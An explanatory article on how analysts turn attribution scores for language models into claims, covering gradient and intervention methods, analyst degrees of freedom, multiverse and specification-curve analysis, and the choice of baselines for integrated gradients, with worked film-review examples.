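# Analyst degrees of freedom in aggregating attribution scores

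## What attribution scores are and how they become claims

Attribution methods are techniques for explaining a machine-learning model's output on a particular input. They give each part of the input, or each part of the model, an attribution score, which is a number that estimates how much that part contributed to the output. Developers use the scores to look for bugs and biases, and interpretability researchers use them to work out which of a model's components carry out a behaviour. To get from raw scores to a published claim such as "the model relies on the actor's name", an analyst makes a series of choices that can affect the claim.

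In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT to label film reviews as positive or negative, then scored the words of one review with several common methods. The word "eastwood" got the highest score in the review under gradient size, the lowest under gradient times input, and a middling one under integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference input. A developer who suspects that the model associates certain names with certain verdicts could not tell from these scores whether the review supports the suspicion or counts against it.

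The suspicion is realistic. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on film reviews. They planted actors' names in about 0.3 percent of the reviews, so that one name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The model then correctly labelled 84 percent of new positive reviews, but only 54 percent when the researchers swapped in the name from the negative reviews. Across positive and negative reviews together, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points.

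### The parts of a language model

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units a language model works on. Common words usually get one token each, while rarer words are split into several pieces, or subtokens. One tokenizer might keep "Eastwood" whole while another splits it into "East" and "wood". The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it (768 numbers in the version of BERT that Bastings and colleagues used).

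The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe each layer as adding to a running vector at every token position. Part of the addition comes from attention heads, which bring in information from other positions. The rest comes from a feedforward block, which transforms each position's vector separately.

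The model's final outputs are logits, one raw score for each possible output, which a function then turns into probabilities. A film-review classifier needs only two logits, one for positive and one for negative, and the gap between them determines the probability of each label. A gradient lists how fast the output changes when each number in an embedding or an internal vector changes slightly.

### Two ways to compute a score

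Gradient-based methods start from that list of rates. The plain gradient measures sensitivity, so a token scores high if small changes to its embedding would change the output a lot. Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds up the products. The result is a straight-line estimate of how much the output would fall if the analyst set the embedding to zero. This estimate can be positive or negative, so a token can count for or against the output, whereas the size of a gradient is never negative.

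Intervention-based methods change something and run the model again. Occlusion deletes or masks a word and records the change in the output. Ablation does the same to a component, such as an attention head, by overwriting its activation (the numbers it computes) with some other value. In activation patching the replacement comes from a run on a different input. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a study of models that predict a property of elliptic curves called the rank, is a recent case. It takes two curves of different rank, a "clean" and a "corrupted" one, copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and scores the result as

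(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is a difference between logits. If the clean run gives 3, the corrupted run −1 and the patched run 2, the score is 3/4: that one activation restores three quarters of the gap.

LIME, a relative of occlusion, hides many random subsets of the words and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. It was the fourth method in the "eastwood" comparison, but where it ranked is unclear. The caption in Bastings and colleagues' paper puts it with the highest scores, while Filippova and Ebert's (2022) blog post about the same work, also titled *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, puts it in the middle.

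The same techniques can score things other than words. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sorts methods for scoring input features, training examples and model components into the same few families.

The two families differ in how much compute they need and how reliable they are. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that interventions need a separate run of the model for every component, while a single backward pass yields gradients for all of them at once. However, the gradients may miss components that affect the output. In their view, no method is clearly best for every purpose.

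Interventions can also miss words that matter. Suppose a review contains two words, either of which is enough to make the model certain. Removing just one changes nothing, so both get an occlusion score of zero. The gradient is also close to zero, because the output has levelled off. The effect appears only when both words are removed together, and checking every combination of n parts takes 2ⁿ runs.

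### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that confusing the two is dangerous. They gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's real reasoning.

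They also showed why explanations that help people are not necessarily faithful. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because a sensible-looking highlight would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached it. The "eastwood" case could lead to a similar mistake. A developer who already suspects a bias towards names will find a bright highlight on a name persuasive because of that suspicion, whether or not the highlight reflects how the model works.

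Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model itself. Two common measures are comprehensiveness, how far the model's confidence drops when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency, how well the prediction is preserved when only those words are left. But removing words produces text unlike anything in the training data, and the model may be reacting to the gaps. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every such test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and describes faithfulness as a validation problem that is still open.

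### One prediction, from output to sentence

In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "Eastwood rescues a tired script" a positive logit of 2.0 and a negative logit of 0.5. The numbers that follow are also invented, and the embeddings have three entries instead of hundreds so that the sums are easy to check.

The analyst has to decide which output to explain. A word can raise the positive logit without changing the predicted label, because it may raise the negative logit too. Our analyst therefore explains the gap between the two logits, here 1.5, which shows why the model chose positive rather than negative. Another option is the probability of the positive label, here 0.82. Its gradient is the gradient of the gap multiplied by 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.15, so the ranking of words within one review stays the same. The choice matters when scores are combined over many reviews,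 because the multiplier shrinks to 0.01 when the model is 99 percent sure, and confident predictions then hardly count. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, also tried the loss, which measures error relative to the correct label. When the model gets a review wrong, scores for the loss concern the correct label, while scores for the top prediction explain the wrong one.

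The analyst next chooses a baseline, the input that stands for the word's absence. For text, it might be a vector of zeros, an average embedding or the embedding of a special mask token. For a component, the replacement might be zero, an average activation, an activation from another input, or noise. Practical constraints can also limit the choice. In their patching experiments, Eshuijs and colleagues used random names of matching length and gender instead of putting a review's original actor back, because the two versions needed the same number of tokens.

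The analyst now has to choose a method for computing the raw scores. Suppose the tokenizer splits the name, and the piece "East" has the embedding (0.5, 1.0, −0.5) and the gradient (0.6, −0.5, 0.2). Gradient times input gives 0.3, −0.5 and −0.1, which add up to −0.3. This suggests that the name pulls the review towards negative. That sum uses zeros as the baseline. If the baseline is instead a mask token with the embedding (0, 1.5, 0), the analyst multiplies the same gradient by the difference between the two embeddings and gets +0.45, which suggests that the name pulls the review towards positive.

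Adding up the products was itself a choice, since each token has a vector of scores and a reader wants one number. Many analysts use the plain gradient and take its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, which for "East" is 0.81. That needs no baseline, but it discards the sign. With plausible values for the other tokens, the two scores compare like this:

| Token | L2 norm of the gradient | Gradient times input, zero baseline |
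|---|---|---|
| East | 0.81 | −0.3 |
| wood | 0.30 | +0.2 |
| rescues | 0.50 | +0.4 |
| a | 0.05 | 0.0 |
| tired | 0.60 | −0.2 |
| script | 0.20 | +0.1 |

"East" is at the top of one column and at the bottom of the other, much as "eastwood" was for Bastings and colleagues. The two scores don't contradict each other because they measure different things. The output is very sensitive to the embedding of "East", and by a straight-line estimate, setting that embedding to zero would modestly raise the positive verdict. A coloured highlight over the word looks the same in both cases.

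The reader is interested in "Eastwood", so the analyst must combine the scores of its two pieces. If the analyst uses the larger of the two norms, 0.81, the word stays in first place, but if the analyst averages them, it gets 0.55 and falls behind "tired". Under gradient times input, the two scores sum to −0.1, and "tired" replaces the name as the strongest push towards negative. Zaman and Belinkov met the same problem between languages. German has two words, "20 Uhr", where English has "8pm", so they added the two German scores before comparing.

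All these scores are computed at the embeddings, where the model starts. An analyst can also compute them at a middle layer, but a score means something different there because attention heads have already moved information between positions. The vector above "Eastwood" may now hold information about "rescues", and the vector above "script" may hold information about the actor. A high score at a position in layer eight is therefore evidence about that position, and only indirectly about the word there.

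Scores from one review reveal little about a model in general, so Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, proposed combining scores over whole datasets. Eshuijs and colleagues average their patching results over 200 cases, as does *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*. The analyst must choose which prompts to include in the average and whether to keep the signs of the scores. If a name scores +0.4 in half of the reviews and −0.4 in the other half, its average score is zero, but the average of the absolute values is 0.4. Depending on the choice about signs, an analyst would report that the name has no effect or a strong one.

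The result is still a ranking, and a claim usually needs a cut-off. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, observed that it is hard to decide how small a score must be before a feature counts as unimportant, especially when the scores decline evenly without a clear gap. A common solution is to keep a fixed number of top features. Müller and colleagues kept 11 words for news texts that averaged 43 words, and four or eight features for their tables of measurements. Bastings and colleagues knew how many tokens to look for in their main experiments because they had planted the decisive ones themselves, but an analyst with an ordinary model does not know that number.

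Last, the analyst puts the result into words. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat-map, the usual picture of coloured words, as a claim that some parts of the input matter more to the model's decision than others. Papers often make stronger claims. "The output is sensitive to the embedding of this name" describes a gradient. "Masking the name lowers the positive score" describes an intervention on particular reviews. "The model relies on actors' names", which is what the developer wanted to know, is a prediction about reviews that nobody has tested.

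The claim in that third sentence is much stronger. Arora and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which shows that any method whose scores add up to the total change in output and combine linearly across models can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model would respond to changes near a given input. Integrated gradients is one such method. Eshuijs and colleagues had better support for their claim about names, because they changed the names and counted the errors.

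## Analyst degrees of freedom and multiverse analysis

An analyst degree of freedom is a choice in an analysis for which more than one option is defensible. For example, an analyst could justify using either zeros or a mask token to represent the absence of "Eastwood". Coding mistakes and choices that the research question settles are not analyst degrees of freedom. A specification is one complete set of choices, from which output to explain to which cut-off to use. The number of possible specifications is the product of the numbers of options for each choice, so it grows quickly. Five choices with three options each give 243 specifications.

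Economists were worrying about such choices by the 1980s, but the idea became widely known through psychology.

### How undisclosed choices mislead

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) reports a real experiment with an impossible conclusion. Students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their birth dates. The Beatles listeners were almost a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the song had no effect, and many fields treat anything below 0.05 as a finding.

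Every statement in the short write-up was accurate. The full version added that some students had heard a third song, that the researchers had asked ten further questions, and that they had checked the result after every ten or so participants without deciding in advance when to stop. They had also adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33.

Simmons and colleagues then simulated experiments with no effect, where a single planned test would give a false positive 5 percent of the time. The rate was 9.5 percent when a researcher could only choose between two outcome measures or their average. It was 7.7 percent when the researcher alone had the option of adding ten participants per group after a first test that was not significant, 11.7 percent with the option of controlling for gender, and 12.6 percent with the option of dropping one of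 three conditions. With all four freedoms together, it was 60.7 percent.

Researchers can favor the analysis that gives a clearer result without being dishonest. In about 30 articles from one psychology journal, the cut-offs for a "too slow" reaction time ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. A researcher who tries two of these and gets a clearer result from one can sincerely conclude that it was the better cut-off.

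Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that a result can mislead even if the researcher never tries a second analysis. They wrote T for a test, y for the data and φ for the analyst's choices, and distinguished four procedures:

- T(y): only one test is possible.
- T(y; φ): the researcher picks one of many possible tests before seeing the data.
- T(y; φ(y)): the researcher runs one test, but picks it after seeing the data and would have picked another if the data had looked different.
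- T(y; φ_best): the researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

Letting the data guide the choice of test invalidates the p-value even if the researcher runs only one test, because a p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with other data. Critics who raise this problem seem to be accusing researchers of running many tests, and the researchers truthfully reply that they ran one. Gelman and Loken thought that most of these researchers had still let the data guide their choice.

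The same thing can happen with attribution scores. Suppose an analyst who suspects a bias towards names sees a high score on "East" and a low one on "wood". She uses the higher score for the whole word, because the first piece identifies the actor. If both scores had been middling, she would have added them, because a word's importance is spread over its pieces. Both reasons are defensible and she computes only one number, but her procedure favours the name in both cases.

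Suppose names don't matter to a model, but under any one specification a given name lands among the top five words by chance 10 percent of the time. If an analyst tried four independent specifications, at least one would put the name there 34 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). The true figure would be lower because real specifications share most of their computation, but a reader who sees only the specification that put the name in the top five will still think the probability of this happening by chance was 10 percent.

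Analysts can reach different rankings even without any randomness. A model usually gives the same gradients each time it processes the same review, so two analysts who pool them differently can each report a reproducible ranking. Each ranking depends on the pooling rule as well as the model, but the paper may not mention the rule, and readers take the ranking as a fact about the model alone.

### From disclosure to the multiverse

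Simmons and colleagues proposed disclosure as the remedy, with authors listing every measure and condition and reviewers asking whether results depend on arbitrary decisions. Their 2018 retrospective, *False-Positive Citations*, puts particular weight on preregistration, a timestamped plan made before the results are known. Preregistration prevents researchers from basing their choices on the data. But they still commit to one specification, so they don't learn whether another equally good one would give the opposite answer.

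Multiverse analysis runs all the defensible specifications and reports all the results. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, trace the name to a 2016 paper by Steegen and colleagues, including Gelman. That paper reanalyzed a study claiming that ovulation changes women's religious and political attitudes, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The data could be processed in different ways, depending on choices such as which days of the cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is "dating" counts as single. Steegen and colleagues took alternatives from the original researchers' own publications where they could, which gave 120 versions of the first data set and 210 of the second. The published effect on religiosity in the first data set was significant, but only 7 of the 120 versions produced a significant effect.

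In *Specification Curve*, a working paper later published as *Specification curve analysis* (2020), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) added a standard plot of the results and a test of them as a whole. They reanalysed a study that reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They found 1,728 reasonable specifications, meaning ones that fitted the theory, were statistically valid and did not duplicate another. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to twelve more. Most estimates had the predicted sign, but only 37 specifications gave a significant result that supported the original finding.

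Critics of the hurricane study had already published four letters, each with its own preferred analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues showed that readers did not need to settle that dispute, because changing almost any arbitrary detail made the effect non-significant, even with the original study's main decisions kept. The method can also support a claim. When applied to a study of hiring discrimination against people with distinctively Black names, it showed that one of two findings was robust and the other weak.

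### A multiverse analysis step by step

The review "Eastwood rescues a tired script" is short enough that we can run a multiverse analysis on it by hand to test the claim that the actor's name matters most.

The analyst first lists the choices. To keep the example short, suppose there are three: the score (the L2 norm of the gradient, or gradient times input with a zero baseline), the pooling rule for "East" and "wood" (sum, average or larger piece), and whether to keep or drop the signs before pooling. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations.

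Each option then needs a justification. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis, suggests asking whether an analysis would pass peer review if it were the only one in the paper. Analysts can look for options in the literature, consult experts or ask several teams to propose their own. All of these involve judgement, so Short and colleagues want analysts to record their reasons and preregister the list of options.

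Some combinations make no sense even though each part does. One example in the guide is an aggressive rule for removing outliers, applied to a small sample that the researcher then analyses with a complex model. In the film review, norms are never negative, so keeping or dropping signs makes no difference to them and three of the twelve combinations are duplicates. Taking the larger of two signed scores would choose +0.2 for "wood" over −0.3 for "East" and throw away the stronger piece, so that combination goes as well. Eight remain, and the analyst runs them all, ranking the words by the size of their pooled scores:

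| Score | Pooling | Score of "Eastwood" | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Sum | 1.11 | Eastwood |
| Gradient norm | Average | 0.55 | tired |
| Gradient norm | Larger piece | 0.81 | Eastwood |
| Gradient times input, signs dropped | Sum | 0.5 | Eastwood |
| Gradient times input, signs dropped | Average | 0.25 | rescues |
| Gradient times input, signs dropped | Larger piece | 0.3 | rescues |
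| Gradient times input, signs kept | Sum | −0.1 | rescues |
| Gradient times input, signs kept | Average | −0.05 | rescues |

The name comes first in three of the eight specifications and "rescues" in four, so the modal share (the share of specifications that yield the most common claim) is 50 percent. The flip rate, the share of pairs of specifications that disagree, is 19 out of 28, or 68 percent. The table also helps locate the disagreement, since averaging never puts the name first, whichever score the analyst uses, while summing does so in two cases out of three.

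A table of hundreds of specifications is unreadable, so analysts use a specification curve instead. Its upper panel plots the estimates from lowest to highest, and marks below each estimate show the choices that produced it. Readers check how wide the range of estimates is, whether it includes zero, and whether the marks for any one option cluster at one end.

To test the curve as a whole, Simonsohn and colleagues randomly reassigned the hurricanes' names, which breaks any link between name and deaths, and reran all 1,728 specifications. Repeating this many times shows what curves look like when names have no effect. An analyst with many reviews could try something similar by comparing the actor's name with a randomly chosen word from each review, but a single review provides too little data for this.

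Some specifications may fail to run. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, recommend reporting these too, because researchers often switch settings to get around a failure and never mention it. One of the studies they reanalysed had found that news outlets cover China more if their country trades more with it. They ran 144 combinations of analysis choices and every estimate was positive, but some of the uncertainty intervals included zero, so the choices affected confidence in the effect but not its direction.

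Rohrer and colleagues warn against treating the share of specifications that support a claim as the probability that the claim is true, citing work that calls this the "illusion of probability". Specifications are not equally likely to be right, and many are nearly identical. Adding two more variants of gradient times input to the table could raise the share supporting "rescues" from 50 to 60 percent without any new evidence about the model.

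### Other reasons why attribution results disagree

An estimand is the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate, so changing it changes the question. An analyst who explains the positive logit and one who explains the gap between the two logits can give the same word different scores. Both are right, and stating which quantity each score refers to resolves the apparent conflict.

Sampling noise comes from which inputs happen to be in the analysis. Suppose a name shifts the logit gap by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 between reviews. An average over 200 reviews then has a standard error of about 0.04, so another 200 reviews could easily give 0.06 or 0.14. Using 800 reviews halves the standard error, but adding reviews doesn't resolve a disagreement between an analyst who keeps the signs of the scores and one who takes absolute values.

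Approximation error is the gap between a quantity and the computer's estimate of it. Software that computes integrated gradients, for instance, samples the path from baseline to input at a limited number of points. For the function x², with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the exact score is 1. Five evenly spaced points that begin at the baseline give 0.8, and fifty give 0.98. An analyst who uses fifty points has a more accurate estimate of the same quantity than one who uses five, so the two choices are not equally defensible.

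Non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations satisfy the same standard equally well, is harder to tell apart from analyst freedom. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, meaning every subgraph that might carry out the task. Many circuits reproduced the network's answers without error, and for each of these, several ways of reading its neurons as logic gates fitted the activations.

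The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and intervening on the network to find places that behaved like each one. They found several perfect matches for each. The standard of success was the same throughout, so an analyst with a single, fully specified method would still have found the two algorithms tied.

Ties of this kind can create analyst freedom, since which circuit gets published may depend on something as arbitrary as the order of a search. More data won't break the tie if the circuits agree on every input. Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria as one response. Another is to stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that predicts the model's behaviour or lets people control it. On that view, a paper can publish one circuit as long as it doesn't present it as the only one.

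### The estimand objection

An obvious objection to the multiverse for the film review is that it mixes the norm of a gradient, which measures sensitivity, with gradient times input, which estimates a contribution.

1. A specification determines which quantity an analysis estimates, as well as how it estimates it.
2. Two specifications with different estimands therefore answer different questions.
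3. Different questions can have different correct answers.
4. So when the answers differ, neither of them is shown to be fragile.

If this is right, a multiverse that mixes estimands exaggerates uncertainty. Rohrer and colleagues report evidence that this has happened. In 2025, the sociologist Katrin Auspurg reanalysed a large multiverse from political science using a single estimand. Many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the spread. Auspurg and a co-author had earlier reached a similar result for a well-known project in which 29 teams analysed the same data.

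A dispute about teenagers' screen use shows the same problem. One team ran a specification curve analysis on three data sets and concluded that any link between technology use and well-being was small. A second team ran its own on the same data, but looked specifically at girls and social media, and found a substantial negative link. The teams disagree partly about which question to ask, and extra specifications cannot resolve that part of the disagreement.

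Few people would dispute steps 1 to 3. Step 4 also holds if each answer is stated with its question, but published claims often leave the question out. For example, "The actor's name matters most" could reasonably be read as a claim about sensitivity or about contribution. When a claim doesn't state its specification, its uncertainty therefore includes the spread of results across all the specifications it could reasonably describe. Rohrer and colleagues make the related point that research questions are often vague enough that the estimand becomes one more researcher degree of freedom, and that a multiverse meant as criticism may include several estimands.

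Authors can answer this reply by narrowing the claim. For example, the analyst could write, "By a straight-line estimate, setting both pieces of the name to zero would change the logit gap by less than doing the same to 'rescues'." Only one row of the table, the signed sum of gradient times input, fits that sentence, so the spread disappears. But the claim now concerns one review and an artificial baseline, and may not be very interesting to the developer who asked about bias towards names.

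Separating the estimands does not always remove the disagreement. The name ranks first in two of the three rows that measure sensitivity and in one of the five based on gradient times input. One could object that sums and averages also answer separate questions, because a sum measures the whole word and an average measures a typical piece. That may well be correct, but then the author has to say which question the paper answers.

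Short and colleagues turn the distinction into a procedure, building on work by Del Giudice and Gangestad. The analyst collects the defensible specifications and sorts them by whether they are equivalent for the purpose, not equivalent, or unclear. The analyst keeps only the equivalent ones when testing a particular effect, but it can make sense to keep them all when investigating why studies in a literature disagree.

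Sorting requires a theory of what the scores mean, and researchers may disagree about that too. In a blog post about her paper with Rohrer and Gelman, Jessica Hullman (2026) sees no reason why agreeing on a multiverse should be easier than agreeing on a single analysis. She points out that an AI agent can already find a paper's decision points and vary them, so labour is no longer much of an obstacle. She thinks the danger is that researchers will use multiverse analysis to put off hard decisions about theory.

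### What reanalyses in the social sciences found

The largest test so far is Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues' (2026) *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. They took one claim from each of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and gave it, with the original data, to at least five independent analysts. The 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses.

Of these, 74 percent reached the original conclusion, 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 percent found the opposite effect. The effect sizes agreed less well. Only 34 percent of the new estimates fell within 0.05 of the original in Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, and 57 percent fell within 0.20.

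Thirty-four percent of the claims were upheld by every reanalyst, and 80 percent by a majority. If every claim had been equally likely to be upheld, a 74 percent agreement rate would have left only about 22 percent upheld by all five reanalysts. Some claims must therefore be much more sensitive to analysts' choices than others. Nearly half of the claims from experiments survived every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies.

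Neither large samples nor self-rated expertise made results noticeably more robust, as one would expect if the spread comes from analysts' choices rather than from noise or incompetence. The figures are still rough, because five analysts cannot cover every defensible analysis, and they had the original paper, which may have influenced their choice of methods. Aczel and colleagues also excluded studies whose published results they could not reproduce.

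The analysts started from a verbal claim, so some of the spread probably reflects different estimands. Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse*, limited that problem by fixing the variables and statistical model and varying only choices they considered arbitrary. They used data from ten large replication projects in psychology, most of which had found average effects close to zero. The 294 studies typically had thousands of possible outcomes each, but in about 70 percent of the studies, even a researcher determined to confirm the hypothesis could not have found a significant effect in the predicted direction with any of those choices.

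That is far less alarming than the 60.7 percent in the 2011 simulations, where the simulated researcher could also switch outcome measures and drop conditions. But effect sizes still varied substantially, and the same choice affected results differently across laboratories that had followed the same protocol. If attribution scores behave the same way, a pooling rule that made no difference in one model could still change the claim in the next, and analysts would have to rerun the alternatives for each model.

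## Choosing the baseline a feature is compared with

In the invented film review, replacing a zero baseline with a mask token changed the score of "East" from −0.3 to +0.45, even though the model, review and method stayed the same. Any method that reports how much a feature contributed has to compare the input with a baseline, and the effect of that baseline is easiest to see in integrated gradients.

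### Integrated gradients and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed the method to fix a flaw in plain gradients. Take a network with one input x whose output equals x up to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient method gives the input no credit, even though raising it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way. The score of feature i is

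IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Its average of ½, multiplied by the distance of 2, gives a score of 1.

The scores of all features add up to F(x) − F(x′), the model's output at the input x minus its output at the baseline x′. This property, called completeness, holds for every baseline, so an analyst cannot use it to choose between them.

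Suppose a model computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂ and the input is (1, 1). The output is zero if either feature is zero. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁.

- From the baseline (0, 0), both features rise together from 0 to 1. Each has an average gradient of ½, so each scores 0.5.
- From (1, 0), x₁ never moves and scores 0. The gradient for x₂ is 1 all along the path, so x₂ scores 1.
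- From (0, 1), x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

The output is 0 at all three baselines, and the scores add up to 1 each time, as completeness requires. Yet depending on the baseline, an analyst could report that the features matter equally, that only x₂ matters, or that only x₁ does. Each report is correct for a different starting state of the lamp. The switches share the credit if both started off, but if one was already on, the other gets all of it.

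### Why zero is not a natural starting point

Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black image as the baseline for pictures and a vector of zeros for text. In the same year, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues showed in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) that a zero baseline can make the scores depend on how the data happens to be encoded. They trained a network to read handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They built a second network for pixel values from −1 to 0 and adjusted its first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks had identical predictions and gradients for every digit, but integrated gradients with a zero baseline produced different heat-maps because zero meant black for one network and white for the other.

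Using the darkest pixel value in the data as the baseline solved that problem, but this baseline failed when the researchers added a checkerboard pattern to every image and again cancelled the change in the first layer.

The same trick works on BERT, a language model that adds an embedding for each token's position to the embedding of the token itself. Adding a constant vector to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position embedding leaves BERT's outputs unchanged, but it changes what a token embedding of zero represents. Baselines taken from the token embeddings, such as a mask token or the average embedding, shift by the same vector, so the scores computed with them stay the same.

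Even when zero has a fixed meaning, it can be a poor way to represent a missing feature. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes a medical model that uses blood sugar. A patient with a level of 0 would be in mortal danger, but with a zero baseline the feature scores 0 because it doesn't differ from the baseline. For the same reason, the black pixels in an image of a killer whale score 0 with a black baseline.

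The article describes several alternatives for images, each of which represents missing information differently and has its own drawback. A blurred copy of the picture removes detail, so the attributions favour sharp edges. The image farthest from the original in colour avoids hiding pixels that match the baseline, but carries a lot of information about the original. Random noise matches a few pixels by chance and hides them. Averaging over many training images avoids dependence on a single colour, but the analyst still has to decide which images to draw from. The article does not identify a best baseline.

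### What absence means in text

For text, analysts mostly choose among five baselines:

| Baseline | What it takes absence to mean | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | No signal | No real token has this embedding |
| PAD, the token that fills up short texts | Nothing was written here | Models normally skip padding, so its embedding may be meaningless |
| MASK, the token that hides words in training | There is a word here, but it is hidden | Many models have no such token |
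| UNK, the token for unrecognised words | There is a word here, but the tokenizer doesn't know it | Rare where tokenizers split unknown words into pieces |
| Mean embedding | An average word | The average may not resemble any word |

Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that a vector of zeros is not a valid text input. They defended it as a baseline by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so the zero vector represents a word with no importance. An analyst can check whether this tendency holds in a particular model.

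Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argued for MASK over PAD. He reasoned that PAD's embedding is untrained and so could happen to lie close to a word with a specific meaning, whereas MASK replaces all sorts of words during training and should ideally be equally close to all of them. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer MASK, but because they suspect that training has changed PAD's embedding. Either could be true, depending on how a model's developers handled padding.

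### Measured differences between text baselines

Sinha Roy and Kundu measured a model's output on inputs made up entirely of one token or the other:

| Baseline | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| MASK | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

By completeness, the scores for a 100-token text leave 1.12 of the output unexplained with a PAD baseline but only 0.07 with a MASK baseline. For a single token, the two baselines are about equally far from zero.

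The choice can also decide which attribution method looks best. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, worried that a straight line between two embeddings passes through points that correspond to no word. They bent the path so that it stayed close to real words, used PAD as the baseline, and beat ordinary integrated gradients in most of their tests. Enguehard repeated the comparison with both tokens. These are his comprehensiveness results for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on sentences from film reviews, after he removed the top 20 percent of words (higher is better):

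| Method | PAD baseline | MASK baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 |
| Discretized integrated gradients | 0.310 | 0.384 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 0.466 | 0.473 |

He tested three models on three collections of reviews. On this measure, the discretized method beat the ordinary one in all nine combinations with PAD as the baseline, sometimes narrowly, and lost in all nine with MASK. The score for gradient times input, which uses neither token, differed by less than 0.01 between the two sets of results, so a change in the test can hardly explain the reversal.

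This casts doubt on Sinha Roy and Kundu's results too. Their method combines MASK with another path through real words, and it scored 0.389 on the same model and sentences. They compared this with 0.248 for ordinary integrated gradients, the same figure Sanyal and Ren had reported with PAD. Enguehard got 0.445 from ordinary integrated gradients by changing only the baseline token. The improvement may therefore come more from the baseline than from the path.

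Enguehard's own method uses a separate baseline for each word, which is the original sentence with only that word masked. The word's scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two sentences. Apart from a final rescaling, this sum is the occlusion score, which an analyst could get by running the model twice. A word that the rest of the sentence makes easy to guess may therefore score low, even if the model uses it. In the lamp example, each switch would score 1, because turning either one off puts out the light, so the total would be 2.

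MASK was consistently the worst of four baselines compared in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025), although all four performed similarly on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The study used four collections of texts and a model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the capacity to set and pursue goals. The researchers also tested zero, PAD and mean baselines, but not UNK. They chose zero, partly because it gave the lowest output at most text lengths. Sequential integrated gradients took about ten times as long as the ordinary method and was better only on comprehensiveness for very short texts.

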